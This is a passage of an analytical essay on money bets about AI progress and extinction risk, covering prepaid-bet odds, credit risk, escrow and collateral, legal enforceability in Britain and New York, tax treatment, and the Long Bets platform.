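The prepaid form also works for events that people would survive. A forum user named Ryan, who expected rapid progress in AI, offered to take $50,000 from Grilo immediately. He would pay back $75,000 if AI could not automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. He showed how he had reached the figure:

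$50,000 × 1.2 × 1.045^5.5 ≈ $76,400

He then rounded the repayment down to $75,000. The last factor is interest at 4.5% a year for five and a half years, which turns $50,000 into $63,700. The factor of 1.2 sets the odds. If AI can do the work, Ryan keeps the money. Otherwise he returns it with interest, plus a fifth of that total. These are odds of 5:1 against automation, an implied probability of 16.7%, which the rounding reduced to 15%.

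A loan would not be the same as this bet, because Ryan would have to repay a loan whether or not AI had learned to do the work. His belief therefore stays in the comparison. The bet is better for him than a loan if

(1 − p)R < X(1 + b)^T

At a loan rate of 4.5%, he should prefer the bet if he thinks automation has a chance of more than 15%.

Separating the odds from the interest requires valuing both sides of the bet at the same date. In one example, the pessimist receives $100 and repays $400 after 13 years, when an ordinary loan would have required her to repay $200. By the end of the bet, the $100 she received is worth $200, and she repays $200 more than she would have on the loan. She is risking $200 to win $200, so the odds are even. One commenter calculated odds of 2:1 for this bet because he divided the extra $200 by the original $100, without adjusting the $100 for interest.

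Grilo and Ryan could not agree on the interest rate. Grilo thought stocks might grow by around 10% a year over the period, and said he would want a rate above 4.5%. At 10%, his $50,000 would become $84,500. If he accepted $75,000 instead, he would expect to end up with $9,500 less than if he had invested in stocks, even if he was certain to win the bet.

Keeping the premium of one fifth on top of a 10% return would raise the repayment to $101,300. Ryan, calculating with 4.5%, would then have had to put the chance of automation at 37% to break even. Even if Grilo had been sure automation would not happen and had asked for no premium, Ryan's break-even probability would have been 25%. Most of the difference between 15% and 37% is therefore unrelated to their views on AI.

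Inflation could also have removed the premium, because Ryan's offer was not adjusted for it. With inflation at 2.5%, the $75,000 would be worth about $65,500 in dollars from the time of the offer. Investing $50,000 at a real return of 5% would produce almost the same amount, so Grilo would have risked his whole stake for no extra return.

He also had simpler reasons to decline. The sum was a large part of his savings, and he agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. He disagreed about whether this would cause explosive economic growth.

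Two people in this position can avoid forecasting returns by setting the repayment in shares. Ryan could have promised 1.2 times whatever $50,000 invested in a stock fund was worth at the deadline, leaving only the multiplier to negotiate. He could have bought the fund with Grilo's money and held it until the result, risking only the extra 20%. This works because he would still be alive to sell the shares if he won.

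### Does the pessimist have to spend the money?

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a bet on extinction can't benefit anyone who doesn't plan to spend all their money before the repayment is due, because what matters is how much people consume, not how much they own. If a pessimist puts the optimist's money in a savings account and everyone dies, she has gained only a larger bank balance.

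Suppose she has €100,000 in savings, earning 5% a year, and wants to spend an extra €10,000 before 2028. If she is alive in January 2028, she will be €12,000 poorer if she used her own money and €20,000 poorer if she took Grilo's terms. If everyone dies first, she will have had the same extra €10,000 to spend either way. Spending her savings is in effect borrowing at 5%, so she should do that before borrowing at 21%.

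A reader of Jones's post at Econlib had raised the same problem in 2012. If collateral limits the bet to what a person owns, she could sell her possessions and spend the proceeds instead of betting. The writer gwern replied that with a mortgage she could spend the money and still live in the house. Another reader suggested a large mortgage on remote farmland, with most of the repayment due at the end, and found it odd that survivalists were not deeply in debt.

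Colbourn replied to Stein-Perlman that he hoped to more than double his capital if people survived. He had start-up investments and cryptocurrency, and thought one start-up in ten doing very well would be enough. If his investments return more than 21% a year, he is right to borrow from Grilo instead of selling them. But as Stein-Perlman had already said of such cases, he would then be betting on high returns, and someone with no fear of AI could make the same bet.

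Others argued that simply having the money is a benefit. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's bet, one person argued that an extra $100 makes Yudkowsky less likely to run out of cash before 2030, so he can afford to spend a little more in the meantime, even if he would never have gone bankrupt. This is correct, but the benefit is small for someone with savings and much larger for someone who is close to running out of money.

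A pessimist with a salary can also spend the money now and repay it from later earnings. *Betting on bad futures* discusses an imaginary Alice who spends everything before her predicted date and then has nothing to return. One participant pointed out that she would still have her skills and could work off the debt, unless she went bankrupt. In a later discussion, somebody proposed making the repayment due a year after the deadline, so the pessimist could spend down to zero and still have time to earn the money back. The optimist should then ask for another year's interest. The plan also assumes that people can still earn a living by working, which is uncertain if AI has advanced a long way without killing anyone.

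The best reply to the loan comparison is that many people can't get the loan. Colbourn had property and investments, but he said that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. Lenders rarely offer unsecured loans with no repayment due for 15 years, because so many of the people who wanted them would default. People whom banks turn down can get cash from a prepaid bet at a price they consider fair.

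When he made the bet, Colbourn could still borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate, he would have owed about €14,200 on a €10,000 loan by January 2028. At 15% throughout, he would have owed €16,700. Both amounts are less than €20,000, even before adjusting that figure for inflation. But he would have had to pledge the cryptocurrency, trust the lending system to keep it safe, and accept that the rate might rise further.

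Grilo's money went straight to PauseAI, and Colbourn thought that a donation there in 2024 was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction benefits him even if he never spends anything on himself. This is a good reason to give early, but it does not show that a bet is the cheapest way to fund the donation. Stein-Perlman advised donating the €10,000 directly.

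### Betting for attention

A loan would not have given Colbourn the publicity he wanted. Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, so he thought only a large sum would have the same impact. He had been offering such bets on X for about a year and was willing to bet up to $250,000.

Some readers pointed to the long discussion under Grilo's post as evidence that the bet had drawn the attention Colbourn wanted. If people survive, he will pay at least €3,300 to €5,800 more than he would with the cryptocurrency loan. Part of this difference is the price of not having to pledge collateral. The rest is roughly what he paid for the attention, which is a small sum by advertising standards.

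The choice of opponent also affects the signal. Colbourn wanted to bet against someone who favors faster AI development and dismisses the danger. Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, so his disagreement was less striking. According to bruce, Colbourn also preferred donors who would not otherwise have given to PauseAI. A donor who would have given the same money anyway adds nothing to the campaign, and Colbourn still has to repay him.

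Yudkowsky's $100 cost him very little, and a commenter under Caplan's announcement mocked the idea of proving sincerity with sums that were trivial next to the bettors' incomes. He risks his reputation, because if people are still around in 2030, newspapers can report that a leading voice on the danger of AI has lost a bet about it. Another writer described this as trading credibility after 2030 for more attention to the danger before then. That trade is sensible if he thinks the years before 2030 are the ones that matter.

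### What a prepaid bet reveals

In the comments on Caplan's announcement of the bet, Yudkowsky warned that it did not necessarily represent a strong view about the date. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol and the other on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit this by giving Caplan a bet that Caplan would win only if the world survived. The terms required Caplan to mention this plan in his announcement.

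Even a serious pessimist would have revealed little about her beliefs by accepting those terms. At a discount rate of 5%, accepting them shows only that she puts the chance of extinction by 2030 above 6%, and at 8% it shows nothing. Colbourn's bets imply a higher minimum, of 33% to 40%, and he has said publicly that his own estimate is above it. But someone with no fear of AI who needed cash badly enough to discount the future at 25% a year would also have gained from Grilo's terms.

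A refusal is even harder to interpret, because people who can borrow at ordinary rates should refuse a repayment of 21% a year, however frightened they are. Caplan's inference that sincere pessimists would borrow heavily avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on the price of any particular bet. It works best for someone who could easily get a long loan and has something she wants to spend it on, but still chooses to save for old age. Her saving is some evidence that she expects to need the money.

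Bets on what happens after superintelligence arrives can isolate the disagreement better. In 2008, a man paid Yudkowsky $10. In return, according to gwern and colleagues, Yudkowsky must pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without any attention to making it friendly and the world does not end. If nobody ever builds one, he keeps the $10, which he would have to repay if it were an ordinary loan, so his views about AI affect whether the bet is better for him than a loan. But the bet has no deadline, and its value still depends on whether superintelligence ever arrives, which, nine years later, the man who paid the $10 called the main issue.

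## Making sure the loser can and will pay

In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist on the first day and then waits years to be repaid. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post on the gold market pointed out that the pessimist's promise to repay might be worth very little. Someone certain that the world would end on 1 April 2020 should be willing to promise to pay any sum on 2 April in return for almost nothing, because she never expects to pay it.

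Another reader pointed out that a person who expects the world to end before 2 April has no reason to own anything on that date, so she might give her savings to her church or lose them in Las Vegas. If she was wrong, the winner would have nothing to collect, and bankruptcy might cancel the debt even if she earned good money later. Collateral would protect the winner, but it would also stop her from using part of her money in the time she thinks she has left.

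Few pessimists are that certain. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 60% and said he planned to keep about half of his money for the years after the deadline. He thought only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying.

Reputation is a better safeguard than the 2007 argument suggests. The pessimist decides whether to pay after the deadline, when she knows that people have survived and that her reputation will still matter. But fear of disgrace can't make her pay if she has already spent the money, and it is weaker if she still expects extinction, only later. Someone who in January 2028 expects extinction by 2030 may not care much about two years of bad press. She may even feel obliged to default if she thinks the money could help prevent the catastrophe. Colbourn rejected this reasoning because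 he thought people sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the danger from AI.

One commenter thought that repaying from later earnings made much less sense for someone who lives on investments than for someone with a salary. The commenter reasoned that a rational pessimist living on investments would have no capital left at the deadline. The people Colbourn owes depend mainly on his investments for repayment.

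### Pricing the risk

Grilo estimated how much of the money he needed to get back before he went ahead. At 5% a year after inflation, each euro he invested in global stocks would have become 1.05^3.67, or 1.20 euros, by the time of the repayment. The bet promised two. He therefore had to expect at least

1.20 / 2 = 60%

of the promised money. That could mean a 60% chance of receiving all €20,000 or the certainty of receiving €12,000. He actually expected about 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him, so he had a wide margin for error.

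The same calculation gives the price for a less reliable borrower. To earn an expected 5% a year on €10,000 over this period, an optimist should ask for €12,000 if payment is certain, €13,300 if it is 90% likely and €24,000 if it is 50% likely. But the optimist can raise the price only so far, because a larger debt is harder to repay.

The longer a bet runs, the less likely the loser is to pay. If there is a 3% chance each year that the pessimist goes broke, loses touch or forgets the bet, the chance of payment is 89% after 3.67 years, but only 67% after the 13 years of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan needs a 94% chance at a 5% return.

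A reader told Caplan in 2017 that Yudkowsky's credit risk was tied to his devotion to his thesis, and that Caplan would probably reassess it as the dangers of AI became clearer. Grilo similarly considered whether Colbourn might keep the money to reduce the risk from AI further. He expected the world to look about as dangerous at the deadline as it did in 2024, so he did not think Colbourn would be much more worried. But that relies on a forecast about AI, so if Grilo is wrong about the pace of progress, he may also be wrong to expect payment.

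In an ordinary bet, the chance of being paid affects the break-even probability in the same way as the relative value of money, because it reduces the value of the winnings but not the stake. Abramovitch, a trader, would have owed Remmelt $25,000 after a crash in the AI market, when a trader might well be short of money. If Remmelt had put the chance of being paid after a crash at only 80%, the break-even probability of a crash would have been 20% instead of 16.7%.

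### Honor, small stakes and instalments

Many bettors rely on honor alone, as the parties to the growth bet do. Publicity makes a promise more believable and puts almost no burden on the optimist, since a default damages the defaulter. Colbourn gave Grilo permission to trash his reputation in public if he did not pay, and said he valued that reputation more than the sums he was betting. A promise backed by reputation is credible only for debts smaller than the reputation is worth, which limits the stakes. An unknown pessimist can't offer this security.

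Small stakes limit the damage if the loser doesn't pay. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in 2026 and can't lose more than that. But a small bet also brings both sides little profit and little attention.

An optimist can also spread his money over several pessimists, but very few people have taken the pessimist's side, and Colbourn has taken it repeatedly. In January 2028 he will owe Grilo €20,000 and bruce $4,375, both before inflation. Several other readers offered him bets of around $10,000, and one was willing to bet up to six figures. Each additional bet he accepted would have made the earlier ones less likely to be paid. An optimist should ask what else the pessimist owes and when it is due, and could require the pessimist to disclose later bets.

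Instalments reduce the amount at risk before the final deadline. In Colbourn's deal with bruce, $3,125 of the $7,500 repayment was due after 16 months. If Colbourn paid that and defaulted on the rest, bruce would have lost about $2,100 in 2025 money, assuming a 5% annual return, instead of the whole $5,000. In exchange, Colbourn has to pay over 40% of the total a year and a half early. A missed instalment would also show bruce that the rest was at risk, although he could do little about it without collateral.

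### Does locking up the money defeat the bet?

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the bet is decided. Both sides of an ordinary bet can deposit their stakes, but they then lose the return on the money. If the parties to the growth bet had used an account that only kept up with inflation, when they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, MacAskill would have given up about $4,400 on his $10,000. Moll would have given up about $17,700 on his $40,000, which is more than the $10,000 he can win. Stakes set in shares, like those of Caplan and Barnett, would avoid most of this loss.

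Full escrow is stranger in a prepaid bet, because a pessimist who receives €10,000 and deposits €20,000 starts with €10,000 less to spend than if she had not bet. According to a commenter who had read their exchange, Yudkowsky told Colbourn that a bet offered him no obvious financial gain if he locked up the money he would have to repay. Another commenter said Colbourn would do better to donate the money himself than to lock up twice as much and never see it again. Colbourn answered that he was going to hold about half of his money past the deadline anyway, and that he would get back any collateral beyond what he owed.

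To test this, take a pessimist with €40,000 who plans to spend half now and keep the rest in case people survive. Her savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, even in escrow. She then decides she wants to spend another €10,000 now. The deadline is 3.67 years away, and all amounts are in today's money.

| What she does | Spends now | Has left if people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to her original plan | €20,000 | €23,900 |
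| Bets, with €20,000 in escrow | €30,000 | €3,900 |
| Spends €10,000 of her savings | €30,000 | €12,000 |

Colbourn is right that locking up the money need not cost him anything extra. An unsecured bet would also have left her with €3,900, because she was not going to spend the €20,000 before the deadline. But Yudkowsky is right that she has no reason to bet, because spending her own savings instead would leave her €8,000 richer if people survive. The escrow would also restrict her if she became sure of extinction the day after the bet, because she could then spend only €30,000 in total, compared with €40,000 if she had never bet.

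Partial escrow doesn't solve her problem, because she can't spend the money she deposits to protect the optimist. If she deposits €10,000, half of the repayment is safe, but she has no more cash than before the bet. If she deposits €5,000 in an account that keeps up with inflation, a quarter is safe and she has €5,000 of new money. Grilo would then have needed a 46% chance of receiving the rest, compared with a 60% chance of receiving the whole repayment without escrow.

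An extinction bet makes more sense if the pessimist can lock up something she can't spend or doesn't want to sell. Colbourn could have put his cryptocurrency into a smart contract, a program that holds coins and releases them on set conditions. Such a program suits an extinction bet because it can release the coins to the optimist on a fixed date without checking who won. That payout would be wrong only if humanity were extinct, when it could harm no one.

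However, the price of the coins might collapse before then. To cover €20,000 even if the price halved, Colbourn would have had to lock up €40,000 worth of coins, or €80,000 worth to allow for a fall of three quarters. He could have kept any gains, but he couldn't have sold the coins in the meantime. Colbourn mentioned the excess collateral and the need for both sides to trust the program as reasons why this approach was difficult.

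### The house in Manchester

Colbourn had offered on X to take up to $250,000 and repay double after five years, but only one person had accepted, for about $30. When he and Grilo discussed terms, he also offered a house he owned in Manchester as security, if Grilo was willing to do the paperwork. A company was letting the house through Airbnb, so it had no long-term tenants, and Colbourn lived elsewhere.

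He had already failed to get a mortgage on the house, so a bet secured on it would have raised cash without making him sell it or set aside savings. Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker here, because a person can't spend part of a house the way they can spend part of their savings.

Grilo said he would try to find out how to write such a contract. One commenter warned that the law might treat it as an ordinary home loan, with all the formalities that involves. Even a valid claim might be worth little, because other lenders could be ahead of Grilo in the queue, and in many places a creditor can't easily force the sale of the home a debtor lives in. The second problem was smaller for a house Colbourn let to visitors, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him the contract would not be enforceable anyway. When another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 if a building secured the debt, Colbourn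 asked whether the reader knew a watertight way to do it.

The legal work would also have been expensive for a bet of Grilo's size. If he saw a 10% chance of default, perfect security would have been worth about €1,700 to him in 2024 money, and legal fees could easily have exceeded that. For a $250,000 bet on the terms Colbourn offered on X, the same security would be worth about $39,000, which leaves much more room for fees.

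The larger bet would have needed much better collateral, though. Colbourn would have owed $500,000 before inflation, so the house would have had to be worth that much after any earlier claims on it. He said he could sell the house in the worst case and had other significant investments. He guessed that his net worth in 2027 would be between $500,000 and $100 million, "assuming no AI-related craziness". The bottom of that range would only just have covered this one debt, and his estimate excluded the kind of disruption he was betting on.

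Grilo went ahead without the house, relying on Colbourn's word and on what he had learned about his finances.

### Guarantors, heirs and charities

A guarantor is someone who promises to pay if the pessimist does not. The published terms of Grilo's and Caplan's bets do not name one. The pessimist would normally pay the guarantor a fee or owe them a favor. A guarantor who saw a 10% risk of having to pay €20,000 in 3.67 years would need about €1,700 at the start to break even, the same amount that perfect security would have been worth to Grilo. The guarantor should not share the pessimist's views, or both may have spent their money by the deadline.

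A clause binding heirs makes them pay the pessimist's debt, and it works only if the pessimist leaves them money. The $200 threshold in Yudkowsky's clause is not adjusted for inflation, but his debt to Caplan is. With inflation at 2.5% a year, an heir who received $201 could owe $276, while one who received $150 would owe nothing.

The clauses covering the optimist's death are simpler. Caplan's heirs can collect from Yudkowsky, and if Grilo dies, Colbourn has to pay the last organization Grilo named, which was The Humane League when they made the bet.

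Colbourn thought that trust was easier to establish if the money went to charity. Grilo said that sending €10,000 to PauseAI felt like making a big donation, which he was used to doing, and helped him justify the agreement to his family. Colbourn's altruistic motive also made Grilo more confident of being repaid.

An optimist who sees some good in the charity loses less if the pessimist defaults. If Grilo had thought a euro given to PauseAI did a fifth as much good as one given to his own cause, he would have needed to expect only 48% of the repayment instead of 60%. But PauseAI can spend the donation at once, so Colbourn has to find the whole repayment elsewhere. A pessimist who wants to enjoy the last years gains nothing from such a bet.

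### Who has paid so far

The debts to Grilo and Caplan are not due yet. Colbourn's first instalment to bruce fell due in July 2026, but whether he paid it is unconfirmed. bruce's March 2025 announcement of the deal did not commit either of them to report payments. A single sentence requiring both to post a confirmation would have helped others considering a bet with Colbourn judge whether he would pay.

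There is also no confirmation that Abramovitch received the $5,000 he asked for in 2026 under the AI crash bet. The terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* set no payment date, and the bet runs until the end of 2026, so Remmelt would not yet be in default if the money were still unpaid.

The best-known accusation of default came in January 2025, when the podcaster Sam Harris wrote that Elon Musk had reneged on a bet the two made about COVID-19 at the start of the pandemic. According to Harris, Musk bet $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would see no more than 35,000 cases (Fortune, 2025). Harris wrote that the $1 million was to go to charity (Mediaite, *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet*).

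Within weeks, official figures showed 600,000 cases and 35,000 deaths. Harris says he texted Musk to ask whether that was more than 35,000 cases and never got a reply (The Daily Beast, *Podcaster Reveals the Spicy Details of His Falling Out With Elon Musk*). All three articles rely on Harris's account, so they show that he accused Musk of defaulting but don't prove that Musk did.

If Harris is right, Musk could easily have paid and chose not to, so checking his finances would not have helped. The bet was a private agreement by text, and Musk faced no public pressure to pay until Harris wrote about it almost five years later. At 1,000:1, Harris needed only a small chance of being paid to justify risking a bottle of tequila, but Musk could save $1 million by ignoring a message. The side that offers long odds has more to gain from defaulting. Escrow would also cost that side more, as with Moll's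 $40,000, because its stake is larger.

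## Whether a court would enforce a private bet

If the loser can pay but refuses, the winner can sue. Whether the suit succeeds depends mostly on which law governs the bet. In Great Britain, courts have treated bets like other contracts since 2007, so the winner of a private bet can usually collect if both sides meant to be legally bound. In New York, the same bet is void. Bettors who live in different places should specify which law applies, although a court may ignore their choice if it conflicts with strong local policy.

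### Great Britain before and after 2007

Section 18 of the Gaming Act 1845 made wagers void, so a winner could not sue for payment. In *Hill v William Hill (Park Lane) Ltd*, a bettor owed a bookmaker £3,635 12s. 6d. on horse races. A committee that settled racing disputes told him in 1946 to pay in instalments, but its decision was not enforceable in court.

Other statutes blocked obvious ways around the rule. A 1710 act voided any security given for gambling winnings or for a gambling loan, so a winner gained nothing by taking a mortgage from the loser.

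The *Gambling Act 2005* repealed all these provisions. Section 335 reads: "The fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement." It came into force on 1 September 2007 and does not apply to earlier agreements. A loan made before that date could still be unenforceable if its terms required the borrower to gamble with the money, as Olswang's *Tamimi v Khodari* (2009) explains.

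A bet can still be unenforceable for the same reasons as any other contract. The official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* mention mistake, illegality and lack of intention.

### Do private bettors need a licence?

Anyone who runs a betting business in Great Britain needs a licence, but under section 296 of the *Gambling Act 2005* a person commits no offence by making or accepting a bet "otherwise than in the course of a business". This exception suits bets on AI better than the separate one for "private betting", which Schedule 15 of the Act limits to bets between people who live on the premises where they make the bet and bets between fellow workers.

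In *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence*, the High Court considered when taking bets becomes a business (Isaacs, 2026). Two retired businessmen had met through a group of friends who lunched together and liked gambling. One took bets by WhatsApp from the other, a multimillionaire, who stopped paying his losses and argued that the first man was an unlicensed bookmaker. The deputy judge agreed that the man taking the bets ran a business. An occasional bet with friends would not have counted, but this man had taken commissions, kept detailed records in spreadsheets and hedged his risks, and he had been placing bets for other people for decades.

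The loser still had to pay more than £840,000 in debts and damages. Isaacs held that the criminal law could punish the unlicensed bookmaker without cancelling his customers' debts. He followed a remark in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* that breaches by a licensed operator do not make its bets void. That remark was not essential to the decision, so a higher court could decide differently on unlicensed betting.

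Colbourn has taken several bets on similar terms and advertised for more, which looks a little like a business. But he has made only a handful, and he pays a premium instead of charging a bookmaker's margin. Even if a court decided he needed a licence, the 2026 ruling suggests he would still have to pay his debts.

### Did they mean to be bound?

Friends often make bets without expecting to defend them in court. English judges decide whether an agreement is binding by looking at what the parties said and did, not what they privately intended. Humphreys' *Intention to create legal relationship* quotes the Supreme Court's version of this test, which also requires the parties to have agreed on all the essential terms. In one case, a judge rejected a claim to a share of a bingo prize because the players had only chatted about splitting their winnings.

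The bet between Grilo and Colbourn looks much more serious. They set exact sums and a date and provided for heirs, and Grilo transferred €10,000. Colbourn could point out that the agreement had only "informal signatures" and that he offered his reputation as security, but a court would probably give more weight to the €10,000 transfer.

The growth bet is less clearly enforceable, because the parties made it on a social network and have not paid any money. But they did write a detailed document, with stakes of up to $100,000 a pair. They have not chosen an arbiter, though a judge could apply the 15% rule to the named series without one. Stating that the parties intend to be legally bound would remove most of the doubt. Bettors who want to rely on honor alone can state that instead.

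### Was Colbourn's advice right?

In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said he had heard second-hand that a lawyer thought a bet secured on his house would not be enforceable. He did not give the lawyer's reasons. If the lawyer meant that English courts refuse to enforce bets, the advice was about 17 years out of date. The lawyer may instead have been thinking of another country's law or of the rules on mortgages, which are a better reason for caution.

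A winner may also need a foreign court to enforce a judgment if the loser keeps his money abroad. The law firm William Fry describes a case in which the Irish High Court refused to enforce a betting company's foreign judgment against a customer, because a 1956 Irish statute prohibited the enforcement of betting contracts.

### New York and Massachusetts

Each US state has its own gambling law, and New York's is about as broad as such a law can be. Section 5-401 of the General Obligations Law, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014), makes it unlawful to bet on any "unknown or contingent event whatever". That includes GDP, unemployment and human extinction. Section 5-411, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* (2014), voids contracts "for or on account of" money wagered in this way.

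A New York bettor might even get back money he has paid. Public.Law's *Contracts Relating to Wagering; Forfeiture and Recovery of Certain Property* lists one section on recovering staked property and another on recovering certain losses. In a prepaid bet, the optimist might therefore recover the $250 he paid but not the $500 he was promised. This could also make escrow less reliable, because the loser might demand his stake back from the person holding it.

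Courts have not always treated the two sides equally. In a 1933 case that LexPlug's *Watts v. Malatesta* summarizes, New York's highest court held that a casual gambler could recover his losses from a bookmaker, and that the bookmaker could not deduct what he had paid out when the gambler won. In most bets on AI, both sides are casual bettors, so the case is little help in predicting which side a court would favor.

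Massachusetts has a narrower but harsher rule on recovering losses. According to the magazine Card Player, someone who loses money at "cards, dice or other game" has three months to sue for it. After that, anyone else can sue the winner for three times the amount. US output is not a game, so someone who had lost and paid a bet on growth probably could not use this rule. The rule covers only money that has already changed hands, so it does not show whether a Massachusetts court would make a loser pay.

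### Could a bet on the economy be a swap?

Federal law may also apply to bets on the economy. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap includes a contract that pays out if an event with potential economic consequences occurs. Read literally, this covers the growth bet and probably Grilo's bet with Manheim on unemployment. Individuals can generally enter a swap only on a regulated exchange, unless they have more than about $10 million invested. A private bet that counted as a swap could therefore be illegal for most people, even in a state that tolerates such wagers.

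Congress probably did not mean to ban a $100 bet between friends on next year's unemployment rate, and a court might well find a way to avoid that result. The disputes of 2026 have been about companies that offer such contracts to the public. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has sued several states to stop them from applying their gambling laws to these companies. The CFTC argues that contracts on events are derivatives, not gambling. But if it wins, it will be harder to explain why the same contract between two individuals is only a bet.

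The DEATH BETS Act would ban contracts on death and war. It passed the Senate on 19 November 2026 and still needs House approval. The ban would apply to companies registered with the CFTC, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*, so it would not directly affect a private bet on extinction.

### Calling the bet a loan

A commenter under Grilo's post suggested writing a prepaid extinction bet as a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay a fixed sum. The pessimist would sign the note for the repayment and secure it with a mortgage. Nobody would be left to enforce the note after extinction, so it would not need to mention extinction and would look like an expensive loan.

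The idea works only for a bet on human extinction. If the debt depends on an event that people would survive, such as the automation of software engineering, the document has to include that condition, and the promise is no longer unconditional.

A loan also has to comply with lending law. Colbourn's offer on X, to repay double after five years, is equivalent to 14.9% a year. The rate in his bet with Grilo is 21% after inflation, so the nominal rate would be about 24% if inflation averaged 2.5%. New York caps the interest on most private loans to individuals at 16% and makes it a crime to charge more than 25%. With inflation at 4%, the terms of the Grilo bet would exceed both limits.

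Under New York law, an optimist could therefore lose whether the court treated the agreement as a bet or as a loan. A bet would be void, and the interest on a loan would be too high. He could argue that it was not a loan because he would get nothing back if humanity died out, but the greater that risk was, the more the agreement would look like a bet.

Great Britain has no general limit on interest, although a court can change a credit agreement that is unfair to the borrower. A mortgage requires a deed, and the lender has to register it to be protected against later buyers and lenders. Lending against people's homes as a business also requires authorization. That requirement would have been less of an obstacle for Colbourn's house, since he did not live there and Grilo was not in the business of lending. Grilo could probably have secured the debt with a properly drafted mortgage.

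### Calling the bet a gift

bruce and Colbourn tried another form in 2025. They wrote Colbourn's promise to repay bruce's donation as a conditional gift deed, a formal document in which one person promises to give another something if a condition is met, here that more than a billion people are alive. bruce published a template because doubts about enforceability seemed to be putting people off such arrangements, but described it as the easiest option available to him, not the one most likely to hold up in court.

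Under English law, a promise to make a gift is usually binding only if it is in a deed. The document must make clear that it is a deed, and the person making the promise must sign it in front of a witness. These formalities also help show that the person meant to be bound. The recipient normally has 12 years to sue on a deed, compared with six for an ordinary contract.

A court could easily decide that Colbourn's payments were not gifts, because courts generally look at what an agreement does and not only at what the parties call it. Colbourn chose the charity that received bruce's money, and he promised to pay back one and a half times as much. A reader of the post called the arrangement "a donation trade", and the post's title presents the deed as an alternative to a wager.

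In Great Britain, describing the bet as a gift would probably make no difference, since a court that recognized it as a bet could enforce it anyway. The deed is still useful there as proof of a serious promise. In New York, the description would matter, but it might not help. If the court accepted that Colbourn had promised a gift, it could refuse to enforce the promise because he had received nothing in return. If it decided that he had made the promise in exchange for bruce's donation, it could treat the deal as a void wager.

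Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-413* (Public.Law), New York also voids mortgages and other securities given for money won at games. A bet on AI is not obviously a game, but the broader ban on contracts "on account of" a wager might also void securities given for one.

### Tax on winnings and losses

British bettors do not usually pay income tax on their winnings. Isaacs cites a 1925 case about a man who lived entirely on what he won betting on horses. The judge called a bet "an irrational agreement" for one person to pay another if something happened, and held that winning one produced no taxable profit. Bookmakers do pay tax, because they organize their betting as a trade. But if the parties write a prepaid bet as a loan, the tax authority might treat the premium as interest. At a 20% rate, the optimist would then owe €2,000 on a premium of €10,000.

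In the United States, winnings are taxable, and the rules on losses became stricter in 2026. A bettor can now deduct only 90% of the year's losses, and only up to the amount of the year's winnings, according to the statute as reproduced in National Law Review. Someone who wins $100,000 and loses $100,000 in the same year pays tax on $10,000 despite breaking even. A bill to restore the full deduction cleared a House committee 38 to 5 in September 2026, but This Week in Gambling's *Push to Pass FAIR BET Act Before End of Year* reported in November that the full House had not voted on it.

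For someone who makes a single bet on AI, the older part of the rule matters more. If she loses in 2034 and has no winnings that year, she cannot deduct any of her loss. If she does have winnings, she must itemize to deduct the loss (Devendorf 2026, *2026 Gambling Loss Deduction*), and many taxpayers do not itemize.

This one-sided treatment changes the fair odds. Take Ann's bet of $100 against Ben's $400, in which her 30% and his 10% gave each of them an expected gain of $50. Suppose Ann pays 25% tax on her winnings and cannot deduct a loss. Her expected profit is now

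0.30 × $300 − 0.70 × $100 = $20

Her break-even probability rises from 20% to 25%, as it would if a dollar were worth only three quarters as much to her when she won. If Ben lives in Britain and pays no tax, he still expects $50. To split the expected profit equally, at about $41 each, he would have to stake about $492 against her $100, which moves the fair odds from 4:1 to 4.9:1.

If both pay the tax, some bets are no longer worth making for both sides. At 4:1, Ben would expect to gain only if he put the chance below 15.8%, and Ann only if she put it above 25%. If two people put the chance at 25% and 17%, no odds would let both expect to gain.

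An American winner who tells the loser to pay a charity may still owe tax on the winnings, and has to claim the donation as a separate deduction. Donors can also have trouble claiming tax relief on the first payment in a prepaid bet. Relief is generally for money given away, and bruce got a promise of $7,500 in return for his $5,000. The loser has a similar problem, because a payment that settles a debt is not an ordinary gift. If Moll loses the growth bet, he may not be able to deduct the $40,000 he has promised to charity.

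## Betting through a charity or an exchange

A bettor who stakes money through Long Bets can deduct it from US taxes immediately, because the site treats both stakes as donations. Kevin Kelly, who founded the site with Stewart Brand in 2002, explains in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the money goes to charity to avoid the laws against wagers. The Long Now Foundation, which runs the site, holds the money and judges the bets, so two strangers can bet without trusting each other. But they give up part of the investment growth and any chance of winning money for themselves.

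### How Long Bets works

Under Long Bets' published rules, a bet must run for at least two years and concern something that matters to society or science. Both sides use their real names and publish their reasons, and each pays a stake of at least $200 when making the bet. According to Long Bets, the stakes go into a portfolio called the Farsight Fund, which invests in a mutual fund. The winner's charity receives the stakes and half of the growth, and the Long Now Foundation keeps the other half.

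Publishing a prediction costs $50. If someone accepts the challenge, the person who made the prediction pays $50 less into the pot. In a minimum bet, the two sides therefore pay $400 in total, of which $350 is invested.

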